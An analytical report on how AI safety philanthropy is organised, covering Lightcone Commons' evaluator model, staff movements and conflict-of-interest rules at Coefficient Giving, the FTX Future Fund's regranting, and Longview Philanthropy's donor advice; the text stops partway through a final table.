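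Habryka personally selects the evaluators, except those whom donors bring, so someone whose judgement Habryka doesn't respect needs a donor's backing to become one. Lightcone also gives evaluators AI tools for assessing applications, which may be another common influence. Evaluators who ask similar models for a first opinion could make the same errors, although they are free to work in their own way.

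Relying on evaluators also saves donors time. Habryka advises donors to set aside about 50 hours to choose projects directly, but only about 10 to decide which unfamiliar evaluators to trust. Busy donors will usually prefer to choose evaluators, and if they all look for someone with an established reputation, they may settle on the same few people.

The 2% fee gives evaluators a financial interest in being among those few. If all the money in a $20 million round went through evaluators, the fees would total $400,000, or about $27,000 each if split equally among fifteen people. With four rounds a year, each would earn around $107,000 annually. An evaluator who directed a quarter of the money would earn $100,000 in a single round.

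Since Tallinn and Moskovitz were to provide most of the first round's money, the easiest way for evaluators to earn more might be to rank projects as those two would. But an evaluator who copies a better-known one gives donors no reason to follow both. The fee rewards evaluators for finding good projects that others have missed, if donors can recognise them. Results in this field are hard to measure, so donors may find it easier to tell whether an evaluator agrees with them than whether a project is good.

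### What could keep them apart

Nobody on the platform can veto anyone else's grant. A project that one evaluator loves and fourteen dislike can still get money if a donor follows that evaluator. Lightcone may refuse to process a grant through its own nonprofit or company, but the donor can then pay the recipient directly. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund did not have that option when the Centre for Effective Altruism was unwilling to process a grant.

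Donors can also use the applications on Lightcone Commons while relying on their own evaluators. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), Max Harms described running a small fund for research on keeping AI systems open to correction. Harms awarded $27,000 in prizes in July and another $48,000 in September, and said the awards reflected one person's perspective. Harms also planned to make very small grants through Lightcone Commons.

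Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or talk to one another. They can keep their written assessments private or take part under a pseudonym. But Habryka expects donors to send less money through people who avoid discussion, because it is harder to tell how they think. The evaluators with the most independent opinions may therefore have less money to direct.

Evaluators can also ignore subjects they know little about. Mowshowitz plans to do so, after finding it impossible to keep track of more than 200 applications in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Specialising should improve each judgement, but fewer people will judge each project. Without the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rule that everyone must skim every application, an applicant in an obscure area may depend on one evaluator even when fifteen are taking part.

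Applicants no longer need a Speculation Grant before evaluators will consider them on equal terms, but the platform has a similar programme for urgent requests. A donor can give a "direct grantor" a budget to spend immediately, and if the next round supports the same project, that round repays the grantor first. Habryka encourages donors to give larger budgets to grantors whose choices evaluators later rate highly. As with Speculators, this rewards grantors for anticipating the panel's opinions. Grantors can also offer their services to other donors, so one person may make quick grants for several donors.

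### Habryka's several positions

In the first round, Habryka ran the platform, chose most of its evaluators and was one of them. Habryka was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor in the round, and heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that needs donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure in 2025.

Lightcone would earn about $730,000 from its 3% fee on the tentative total, before discounts for large donors. Its income still grows with donations, so it has a reason to keep Tallinn and Moskovitz satisfied. A reader of Mowshowitz's post wondered how Lightcone could provide continuity for other groups when it often seemed close to running out of money. Habryka plans to publish the software's code, which would let someone else run a copy if Lightcone failed.

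None of these positions lets Habryka spend a donor's money without permission, and donors can see almost all the evaluations before they commit. Habryka's influence comes mainly from choosing the people donors hear from and managing the staff who rate applications. Ordinary recusal would not limit this influence, because Habryka could stay out of every decision about Lightcone Infrastructure and still have picked most of the people who made those decisions.

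The launch post sets no recusal rule for evaluators. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Nathan Young (2026) called for stronger reporting of conflicts of interest. Young suggested letting people bet on whether Lightcone's evaluators would fail to declare a conflict that later turned out to be important. Young also wanted donors to pay for investigations of Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, even if the findings were unwelcome.

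### Would ordinary foundations do better?

Mowshowitz expects employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to give a lot of new money once those companies go public. Mowshowitz argues that, by default, much of it will go to safe, easily understood choices or to regranting organisations that are "highly bureaucratized and conservative" and make correlated mistakes, such as all missing the same small or strange opportunities.

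The argument is plausible, and the Long-Term Future Fund's last years give it some support because its host's legal and reputational worries narrowed what it could fund. But Mowshowitz gives no data comparing such organisations with independent evaluators, and he earns fees if donors choose Lightcone Commons. The platform removes some causes of correlated mistakes, such as committees that need everyone's approval, but it may introduce others if most donors follow a few people whom Habryka selected.

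Mowshowitz also worried that evaluators could end up with worse information, because people who want money may stop speaking frankly to them. This had not happened during four rounds at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The risk could be greater for well-known evaluators who stay in the role and may direct money for several donors. Young had heard that whole groups of friends performed for the regrantors of the FTX Future Fund, which gave many people budgets for making grants in 2022.

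### Manifund's public regrantors

The FTX Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private to avoid distorting the community around them. Austin Chen of Manifund, replying to Young, respected that reasoning but thought the secrecy might not have worked. Manifund names its regrantors, so anyone can check whether they also work for or advise other funders. Nobody can do this for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, who are anonymous.

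Manifund's 22 regrantors each decide alone and have paid out an average of roughly $230,000, though some will have given far more than others. If fifteen evaluators divided Lightcone Commons' tentative first-round money equally, each would direct about $1.6 million. An evaluator's mistake affects more money with every donor who follows that person, while a regrantor's mistake affects only one budget.

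Regrantors may still think alike because they read the same research and know many of the same people. But an applicant rejected by one can approach 21 others, none of whom needs to persuade a donor first. The two systems also share applicants, so a project that no regrantor funded could get another chance from the evaluators, with much more money available.

### The first round's results

Habryka had promised recommendations by 23 October 2026. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided and published a report on them. The round may have been larger than the $15 million to $25 million Habryka forecast in July. Manifund reported in its bulletin that the platform's total for 2026 was $45 million, and the second round is not due to finish until January 2027, so either the first round was roughly double the forecast or the bulletin's figure includes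 other money.

A full account of who directed the money depends on what the participants choose to publish. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* says donors can decide whether to publish their grants, and evaluators can decide whether to publish their funding orders and how much of each recommendation was funded. A list of recipients alone would not show whether fifteen people shared the decisions or two made most of them.

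The formula for the effective number of judges can show how much this matters. Let *wᵢ* be the share of the money that evaluator *i* directs, and suppose that each evaluator misjudges the value of their grants per dollar by an error with variance σ². If any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of *r*, the error for all the grants together has this variance:

variance = σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)Σ*wᵢ*²]

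The effective number of judges is therefore 1 / [*r* + (1 − *r*)Σ*wᵢ*²]. With equal shares, this is the same as the earlier formula. The table applies the new formula to three invented ways of dividing the money among fifteen evaluators.

| Division of the money | Effective judges at *r* = 0 | Effective judges at *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 15 | 3.9 |
| Three people direct 20% each, and twelve share the rest | 7.5 | 3.3 |
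| One person directs half, and fourteen share the rest | 3.7 | 2.4 |

If half the money follows one person's judgment, recruiting more evaluators does little good unless donors also move money to them. An evaluator with a very different background could help more, but would first have to impress either Habryka or a donor.

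## Coefficient Giving: where its grantmakers came from and where they went

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons must persuade donors before they can direct any money. Coefficient Giving's program officers already have a main donor, whose AI grants could reach $1 billion in 2026, so the opinions they bring from earlier jobs affect far more money. When they leave, they may take those opinions to another funder, or take their knowledge of how Coefficient makes decisions to a group that wants a grant.

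### Moves in and out

The table lists moves for which both the old and the new employer are on record.

| Date | Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February 2017 | Nick Beckstead | Future of Humanity Institute (research fellow) | Open Philanthropy (program officer) |
| April 2021 | Asya Bergal | Long-Term Future Fund (stayed on as chair until 2023) | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2021 | Nick Beckstead | Open Philanthropy | FTX Foundation (chief executive) |
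| November 2022 | Max Daniel | EA Infrastructure Fund (stayed on as chair until 2023) | Open Philanthropy |
| By late 2025 | Unnamed former staff | Coefficient Giving | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models |
| By September 2026 | Jacob Trefethen | Coefficient Giving | OpenAI Foundation (health) |

*Nick Beckstead*, an online biographical entry, lists Beckstead's career moves. He went from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to humanity's survival, to Open Philanthropy, which also funded the institute, and then to a new funder. Bergal and Daniel came from funds that Open Philanthropy supported. At least two other senior people have left. Holden Karnofsky, who set the standard for Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants in January 2023, had left by some point in 2024, and Ajeya Cotra had left by July 2026.

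Trefethen leads the OpenAI Foundation's work on using AI to prevent and treat disease, so this move has no direct bearing on AI safety grants. But the foundation, the field's largest new source of money, has hired from Coefficient, the largest existing funder, just as it hired Michael Belinsky from Schmidt Sciences. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the two organisations share notes and that many of their areas overlap, including AI resilience.

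A few well-known cases can't show how common such moves are at an organisation with about 75 people working on AI. Berger (2024) reported in an annual review that Open Philanthropy had more than doubled its staff across all causes, to about 110, by March 2024. The new staff could have made the old links less common or brought similar ones, depending on where they came from. Berger told Smith that many staff come from outside effective altruism, but the example was a vaccine developer, which is little evidence about the AI teams.

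### The FTX Future Fund: a separate fortune

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, wanted to spend much of his fortune on the long-term future. His money was independent of Moskovitz's, so the FTX Future Fund came close to testing whether separate money is enough to produce separate judgement. If it is, the fund's grants should have been noticeably different from Open Philanthropy's.

Beckstead ran the Future Fund, months after leaving Open Philanthropy. The rest of the launch team were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in its first four months.

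| How the fund found the grant | All grants | AI grants |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's own choices | 25 ($73M) | 1 ($5M) |
| Open call for applications | 69 ($27M) | 15 ($5M) |
| Regrantors | 168 ($31M) | 60 ($11M) |
| Total (rounded separately) | 262 ($132M) | 76 ($20M) |

The grants that staff chose themselves were the most like Open Philanthropy's. Beckstead and colleagues had expected that other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway, and their experience was consistent with that. They found this unsurprising because the work continued what Beckstead had done at Open Philanthropy. The largest of these grants included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead was a trustee in 2017. Lightcone Infrastructure received $2 million. Open Philanthropy has funded both Longview and Lightcone.

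The fund's resemblance to Open Philanthropy was not due only to one person's taste. The fund also borrowed Open Philanthropy's 10% cap on university overhead charges, and it thanked colleagues there, among others, for help it relied on extensively.

But staff chose only about a quarter of the AI money, compared with 55% of the total. Regrantors chose just over half of the AI money, so for AI the test depends mostly on who the regrantors were.

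### How the fund chose its regrantors

The fund invited a first group of about 20 regrantors. According to *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, the announcement of the scheme, it planned to find later ones partly through its existing networks and partly through a public process open to applications and nominations. It tended to favour people who didn't already have easy access to money. By April it had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and more than 50 recommenders, who could propose grants but had no budget. Chance partly determined who got which role.

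Some readers of the June update defended the fund for keeping the regrantors' names private. One thought a public list would let people game the system, and another had heard from a former grantmaker who moved on partly because so many people flattered them. But without the names, it is impossible to measure the overlap in people between funders now.

The fund discouraged overlap in grants by telling regrantors that it was less likely to approve money for organisations that effective altruist funders usually supported. Beckstead and colleagues reported that they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the opportunities that received regrants. They also estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor.

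So the regrantors mainly supplied information. They knew about projects that the staff had never heard of, but mostly liked what the staff would have liked. On these figures, roughly $6 million of the $31 million went to projects that needed someone else's judgement to get funded. The people running the programme, who were keen on it, made that estimate halfway through. The regrantors also had a reason to think like the staff, because part of their pay depended on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, so any variety came from the remaining minority.

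The fund had hoped its open call would bring in proposals from founders in neighbouring fields, but most of the interesting applications came from people who already worked in its areas or belonged to the effective altruism community. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for outsiders with full-time jobs to hear about the call and work out a proposal. That seems fair, so the result may reflect the deadline as much as a shortage of outsiders with good ideas.

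Another reader, Parker Whitfill, proposed using the random element in the choice of regrantors to find out which kinds of grantmaker make better grants, much as economists use the random assignment of judges to cases. The results could have been the best available evidence on how much the choice of grantmaker matters. The fund planned a systematic review after the trial ended in October 2022, but it collapsed in November.

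### What the collapse did to recipients

Earlier in 2022, Bankman-Fried's fortune was estimated at $24 billion. It had almost disappeared by the time Beaty and Gamboa (2022) wrote about FTX's bankruptcy in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles*. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. In their open letter, which Reynolds (2022) covered in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, they said they were "devastated" about the many promised grants they apparently couldn't pay.

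Some recipients never got the money they were counting on. Others had received it but worried that the bankruptcy court would make them return it, or that keeping it would be wrong. Open Philanthropy invited both groups to apply for replacement funding if they worked in its areas, but it wouldn't guarantee to cover money that creditors might reclaim. It later recorded $753,162 in funding to help individual grantees move into other work, not counting its grants to affected organisations.

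These applicants faced a higher bar than before. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments for roughly seven weeks, until about the end of 2022, while it ranked nearly every longtermist grant it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders. According to *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023), each team leader ranked their own team's grants, and Karnofsky merged the rankings into one list, divided it into tiers and worked out how far down the budget would stretch. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own recent spending would clearly have qualified under the new standard, and up to 70% would have under certain conditions.

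Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the grants Open Philanthropy had recently chosen to make would have passed, so nearly half would have failed. He stressed that this didn't make those grants bad. But a project that the Future Fund had approved and Open Philanthropy rated as middling had lost both possible funders.

Readers asked Karnofsky to publish the tiers. One reader, who helped start new charities, argued that publication would let other funders fill gaps they thought Open Philanthropy had missed. Rethink Priorities, Lightcone and other groups volunteered to have their tiers made public, but some readers feared that people would misread the tiers as rankings of whole organisations. Publication would also have shown where Open Philanthropy placed the FTX grants, and so how much the two funders had agreed.

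The two fortunes weren't fully independent either. Karnofsky gave the fall in Meta's share price as another reason for raising the bar, since Moskovitz's wealth came from Facebook. Both donors made their money in technology and had less to give at the end of 2022 than at the start, though for very different reasons.

### A policy that treats close ties as useful

According to Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, many staff are active in organisations and communities that benefit from its grants, or have close personal ties to them. Coefficient thinks these connections can help by giving staff context and information. It wants to manage the conflicts of interest they create without losing that knowledge.

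Anyone who investigates or recommends grants must keep a list of relationships that could overlap with their work. It covers family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, sources of financial support, and professional mentors and mentees. They update it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list, consults leadership and recommends what to do about each conflict. The mildest step is to tell the others who must approve the grant. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer assess the grant, and the strongest is to take the investigator off it.

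The choice depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers faced the same problem with recusal, but Coefficient has far more staff, so it should be able to find a substitute more often. Disclosure to "other approvers" is the mildest step and may not achieve much. Since Coefficient shortened its approval process, disclosure can mean telling a single colleague, who may also know the applicant.

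Coefficient generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, since board members owe the organisation loyalty and confidentiality. It suggests that they attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead. This avoids a legal duty to the grantee, but program officers can still end up assessing plans they helped shape.

The requirement to list mentors and past employers is relevant to shared judgement because people often learn from them what good work looks like. An officer who came from another funder would have to list that funder if it could receive a grant, but would not have to list the views they picked up there.

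Outsiders can't see how well any of this works. Open Philanthropy used to publish many of its staff's relationships with grantees, but generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says one reason was that some disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. That is reasonable for friendships and romances, but Coefficient could still publish how many grants each year led to a recusal or an independent review, without naming anyone.

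### The charge of insularity

Transformer, a publication about AI, argued in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that such ties have drawbacks. The article disclosed that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. That funding evidently didn't prevent Transformer from criticising the circle of donors and researchers around Coefficient, although most of the criticism concerns how researchers work, not how Coefficient chooses grants.

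Transformer's main example is METR. The nonprofit's founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient, Longview and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, once worked at OpenAI and now heads safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the article, Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Coefficient's policy requires grant investigators to disclose such relationships when they overlap with their work, and Transformer doesn't claim that anyone mishandled this one. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought that those involved dealt with such tensions in good faith.

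The article adds that a close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism funds much of the training that brings new researchers into the field, through programmes such as MATS. These donors therefore help decide whom grantmakers can hire or fund a few years later. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, so its selectors now have a good deal of influence over who enters the field.

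Transformer worries that funders and researchers who live and work in the same few places may mistake groupthink for truth and let a handful of ideas set the field's priorities. It cites mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of an AI model do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers".

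This explanation comes from one critic, whose own organisation also seeks grants. Interpretability could have attracted money because many people separately found it promising. The article also mentions that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work, which suggests that people in the field can change their minds about a favoured idea, but doesn't show whether the funders did.

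The argument for favouring people already known is that it saves time. Alex Altair, a researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone already known than to check a stranger from the internet. Many people in the field expect AI to transform society within a few years, so they see a month spent checking references as a long delay. The argument is strongest for small, urgent grants. Relying on familiarity mostly disadvantages strangers, who need either a slower process or an introduction, and the errors are hard to notice because nobody follows up on the people they never vetted.

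### What staff believe and what the donor will fund

This report has so far treated the views of the people who investigate grants as the funder's own, but in 2024 the main donor, Good Ventures, overruled them. Good Ventures has no full-time staff and relies on Open Philanthropy and GiveWell for research and recommendations. It announced that it would leave a handful of smaller areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and by default would stop expanding into new ones. It said the decision was made by Good Ventures, "not by the staff of Open Philanthropy", and was no judgement on the value of the grantees' work.

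Good Ventures didn't list the areas. In his forum post about the decision, *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Berger named one that staff had wanted to explore, research on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Readers who knew of others listed wild animal welfare and the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Habryka said Lightcone Infrastructure could no longer get grants either, despite working on AI safety. He thought the new policy worked more like a blacklist of certain methods and associations than a shorter list of priorities.

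Moskovitz told critics in the comments that he had generally thought the dropped areas valuable in expectation. But each one took energy and attention and exposed him to disputes, and he preferred to put his effort where he was more convinced. He felt responsible for whatever his money supported, including speakers he loathed at events he had helped fund. He had disagreed with the outcomes of too many grants to trust the community's judgement by default, and he wrote that he didn't "sufficiently trust OPs judgement either."

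He also told Habryka that many people at Open Philanthropy disagreed with him and wanted to keep working with the groups concerned. Berger's post was more diplomatic, but he expected program staff to face tighter limits on what they could recommend, and he called relying so heavily on one donor a structural risk. One anonymous commenter had heard that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders also wanted to drop these areas, so donor and staff may not have been as clearly divided as the announcement implied.

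Grant lists are therefore an imperfect record of what grantmakers think. If Open Philanthropy and another funder both gave nothing to AI welfare research in 2025, one funder's staff might have thought the research useless while the other's had recommended it without success. A program officer who disagrees with the donor could also make different grants after moving to a funder with different limits. Beckstead's staff-led grants at the Future Fund looked much like Open Philanthropy's, but that was in 2022, before Good Ventures narrowed what it would support.

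Several readers suggested ways for Moskovitz to fund things without having to answer for them. One was to give a large sum to an independent regrantor and let it choose the grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. People in San Francisco blamed him for supporting the district attorney Chesa Boudin because of a 2019 grant to a group that backed Boudin years later, although Moskovitz hadn't voted for him. If a donor expects to be blamed anyway, adding layers of grantmakers doesn't give any of them much more freedom.

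### Who could replace the money

It isn't clear which donors took over the abandoned work. Macroscopic Ventures funds work on AI welfare, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Lightcone, but neither is known to have done so because of Good Ventures' decision.

Habryka argued that Open Philanthropy had made the shortage worse by discouraging work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, which might have drawn in more donors. Another commenter replied that Tallinn was already paying for both, and that money from Open Philanthropy would have made the two funders less independent of it. Habryka answered that Lightspeed had asked only for development and running costs, so that donors besides Tallinn could use it. Moskovitz was sorry that staff might have discouraged Habryka. He had become hopeful about a wider range of donors when FTX appeared, and became fixated on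 the problem again once FTX was gone.

The withdrawal also pushed Open Philanthropy to look for other donors sooner. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), its chief executive described a major change of direction as Good Ventures neared its intended level of spending. Tuna later told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that donors other than her and Moskovitz gave more than $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, across all causes. Habryka doubted that having other donors would make staff freer in what they recommended, because they might still avoid anything that could embarrass Moskovitz. Moskovitz hoped it would, and offered to leave the board.

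Good Ventures has since reversed part of the decision. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that it was again open to recommendations on the moral status of AI systems, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. In 2026 Moskovitz joined the first round of Habryka's Lightcone Commons. Two years earlier he had written that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community around LessWrong, which includes Habryka. On the platform he can use that community's evaluators and still approve each of his grants.

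## Longview Philanthropy and other donor advisers

When Moskovitz and Tuna started giving money away, most people told them to focus on their passions. Tuna recalled in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that this didn't help them much, so they helped build their own adviser, which became Coefficient Giving. People who get rich today don't need to build one, because several organisations will now tell them where to give. The donors still own the money, but the adviser may choose nearly all of the projects.

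Longview Philanthropy is the main specialist in this work. It directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. That total includes its work on nuclear weapons, so the $60 million in Manifund's table somewhat overstates its AI giving.

### From the first call to a grant

In early 2025 Longview began offering advice to people who wanted to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and already accepted the case for it. A donor first has a call with Longview's chief executive, Simran Dhaliwal, or a program officer, who asks about their interests, location and industry. Longview then matches them with grants, and it needs the personal details because some projects can only take money from certain kinds of donor. People who give more than $1 million a year also get briefings, introductions to experts and other philanthropists, checks on grantees and reports on results.

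Longview Philanthropy's grantmakers look for proposals, work on them with the applicants, estimate their cost-effectiveness and consult colleagues and outside experts, according to its June 2026 job advert, *US AI Policy Grantmaker*. Some investigations are very brief. A separate content team writes the recommendations that donors read.

According to Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, the donor can then pay the group directly or put money into one of Longview's funds. Donors who pay directly can refuse each grant, while those who give to a fund trust Longview's staff to choose the grants.

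### Why public grant lists miss the advice

A grant that a donor makes on Longview's advice appears under the donor's name, or nowhere if the donor gives privately. Grants from Longview's funds are not much easier to trace. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the private fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations. The full report on those payments is available only to people considering giving more than $100,000.

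Longview published the grants of its Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to any donor, but the fund raised only $1.5 million in 2025, about 2.5% of what Longview directed. Impala's *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*, a database profile of Longview's American arm, lists only five grants.

Longview says secrecy lets the private funds support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". This is reasonable, since a group lobbying against an AI company may not want its donors' names made public. But it also prevents outsiders from comparing Longview's choices with Coefficient's, which would be the most obvious way to test whether the two judge alike. The remaining evidence is about who works at Longview, who funds it and who sits on its boards.

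### From borrowed judgements to an AI team

Longview once relied openly on other funders' expertise. When its Emerging Challenges Fund opened in 2022, Longview told a prospective donor that the fund's AI and biosecurity grants were "heavily informed by others with expertise in those areas", including Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. None of the fund's managers specialised in AI, so if Open Philanthropy had misjudged an AI project, Longview would often have had no way of noticing.

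In early 2025 Longview Philanthropy had two AI grantmakers, Zach Freitas-Groff and Aidan O'Gara. By November 2026 Longview listed ten people on AI grantmaking, plus a donor adviser who also investigates grants. O'Gara was no longer among them. The table gives the backgrounds of six of the ten, taken from Longview's staff biographies.

| Person | Work at Longview | Other positions, past or present |
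|---|---|---|
| Michael Aird | Leads AI grantmaking | RAND's AI security centre; Future of Humanity Institute; Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (co-founder); Centre for the Governance of AI (affiliate); MATS (board member) |
| Suryansh Mehta | Chief of staff, AI | Center for AI Safety; Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | Digital minds and AI governance | Economics doctorate at Stanford; Innovations for Poverty Action |
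| Ajay Karpur | AI security | RAND's AI security centre; Coefficient Giving (biosecurity); Amazon |
| Harrison Gietz | AI grant investigations | ERA Fellowship; Cambridge AI Safety Hub; programmes at MATS and the Center for AI Safety |
| Austin Smith | Digital minds | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence; fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Pivotal Research |

Only Karpur came from another of the field's main funders, and he worked on biosecurity there. The overlap is mostly in the research groups that trained these people. Longview Philanthropy's *Aidan O'Gara* lists O'Gara's earlier jobs. Counting him, four of the seven have had a position at the Centre for the Governance of AI and three have spent time at the Center for AI Safety. Both groups get money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longview has hired people who can check claims about AI themselves,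 but many of them came from the same few places where other funders look for good projects.

Aird's seat on the board of MATS is a more ordinary conflict of interest. Coefficient generally discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards, and it has supported MATS since 2019. If Longview recommends MATS to donors, someone other than Aird should make that judgement.

Longview's grants for work on digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own) are the best evidence that it makes its own choices. It launched a fund for this work in 2025, the year after Good Ventures declined to expand into the subject. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it, so Longview may have disagreed with Moskovitz more than with his advisers.

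A reader who endorsed the Frontier AI Fund publicly declined to endorse this fund, expecting it to pay for unfocused recruitment of people interested in whether AIs are conscious. The fund's manager replied publicly that around half of recent spending had gone to building the field and 40% to research, and argued that the specialists needed for the critic's priorities mostly didn't exist yet.

So the 2022 description is out of date, though not entirely. Giving What We Can's page on the Emerging Challenges Fund still described Longview as basing some decisions on its own reading of other funders' evaluations. Longview also looks for projects "that the largest donors are unlikely to fully fund". Some of these will be projects that Coefficient dislikes, and on those Longview offers a real second opinion. Others will be projects that Coefficient likes but has already given as much as it wants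 to, so Longview's donors add to a grant that Coefficient approved.

### Who pays Longview, and who sits on its boards

Longview doesn't charge donors. It argues that it can give independent advice because separate supporters pay its running costs. This removes one bad incentive, since Longview's staff can tell a donor that an idea is poor without losing a fee. An evaluator on Lightcone Commons, by contrast, earns more by attracting donors' money.

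Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, is also the largest known source of that support. It lists ten grants to Longview worth $22.3 million, of which about $20 million was for operating costs. This includes the large grant of October 2024 and four earlier ones that Open Philanthropy puts at roughly $4 million in total. The FTX Future Fund gave Longview another $15 million in 2022.

There is no sign that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has used these grants to influence a recommendation, and it has good reasons to want more donors in the field whatever they fund. But Longview would take a risk if it told its donors that Coefficient's favourite grantees were a waste of money. If Longview published examples of its disagreements with Coefficient, it would be easier to believe that this risk doesn't affect its advice.

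Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure* lists Dhaliwal, Peter McIntyre, Richard Parr and Jona Glade as directors of its British legal entity, and Ben Millwood, Justin Rockefeller and Tyler Whitmer as directors of its American one. According to the Longterm Wiki, Glade is also chief executive of the Astralis Foundation, the British and Swedish donor pool. Manifund's bulletin put Longview's expected giving for 2026 at $350 million in July and $200 million in November, and Astralis's at $100 million. On either figure, the two together would direct more money than anyone else except Coefficient.

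The link is weaker than those sums suggest. A board usually appoints and supervises the chief executive and leaves individual grants to staff, and Glade's seat gives no formal say over the American entity, which is responsible for its own activities. But the seat does put Astralis's head in a good position to learn what Longview is planning. Although Astralis is fairly new, it also has a tie to a second funder, because Lowe Lundin led its AI grantmaking before taking over the Transformative AI Fund.

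Macroscopic Ventures is a funder, not an adviser, but some of its people have also worked for another funder or a grantee. Ruairi Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded it in 2019. In 2021 Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, was helping to choose the Long-Term Future Fund's managers. According to Forethought's *Stefan Torges*, Torges launched a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk and oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants as Macroscopic's managing director. The Center is a past Macroscopic grantee.

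EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* also lists investments in Anthropic's first two main funding rounds. Macroscopic's wealth will therefore tend to rise and fall with that of Anthropic's staff, who may soon be among the field's biggest donors. Macroscopic has a team of 14, and its $100 million ceiling for 2026 covers investments as well as grants.

### Independent money, chosen by one adviser

The Emerging Challenges Fund had two tests for grants beyond Longview's usual criteria. They were whether a wide range of donors could understand the case for the project, and whether the recipient would benefit from a more diverse set of funders, for instance because it needed to show that it was independent of major donors and the AI industry. Grantees often, but not always, passed the second test.

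In 2024, more than half of the fund's money went to civil society groups helping to draft the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Such groups have reason not to depend on a technology billionaire, and a grant from this fund let them point to many small donors instead. The fund had 2,171 donors in 2025, who gave about $690 each on average.

Four fund managers, with help from colleagues, chose the grants for all 2,171 donors, so a group that lost Longview's confidence would have lost all of those donors at once. The fund could protect a grantee against the politically damaging charge that one rich person controlled it, but it offered little protection against one adviser's mistake. Giving What We Can also warned that major funders would often respond to the fund's grants by giving less to the same groups.

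Longview is now closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which had granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022. Longview explains in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that running the fund well took sustained attention and that its own strength is in advising major donors. It pointed small donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which had given money to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

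### Coefficient as an adviser

Coefficient Giving is both Longview's largest known backer and its largest competitor for donors' attention. Muehlhauser said in May 2026 that Coefficient was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give, which implies that its reach extends well beyond Good Ventures' money. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that giving by other donors, across all causes, more than doubled in 2025 and that the team working with them grew from two people to ten. Coefficient has since hired Joe Huston to lead that team and expand its tailored advice for major philanthropists.

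Tuna describes Coefficient as infrastructure that other donors can "plug into", with pooled funds, research and grants that are ready to make. She has noticed that donors are reluctant to build their own foundations from scratch. Sharing this infrastructure saves a great deal of duplicated work, but it also means that donors who could have set up their own teams, and perhaps reached different conclusions, will rely on Coefficient's program officers instead.

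### The money that may be coming

Advisers matter more if many people become rich at once and have little time to give their money away. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) used May 2026 valuations to estimate how much the AI boom could add to giving.

| Source | Calculation | Assets |
|---|---|---|
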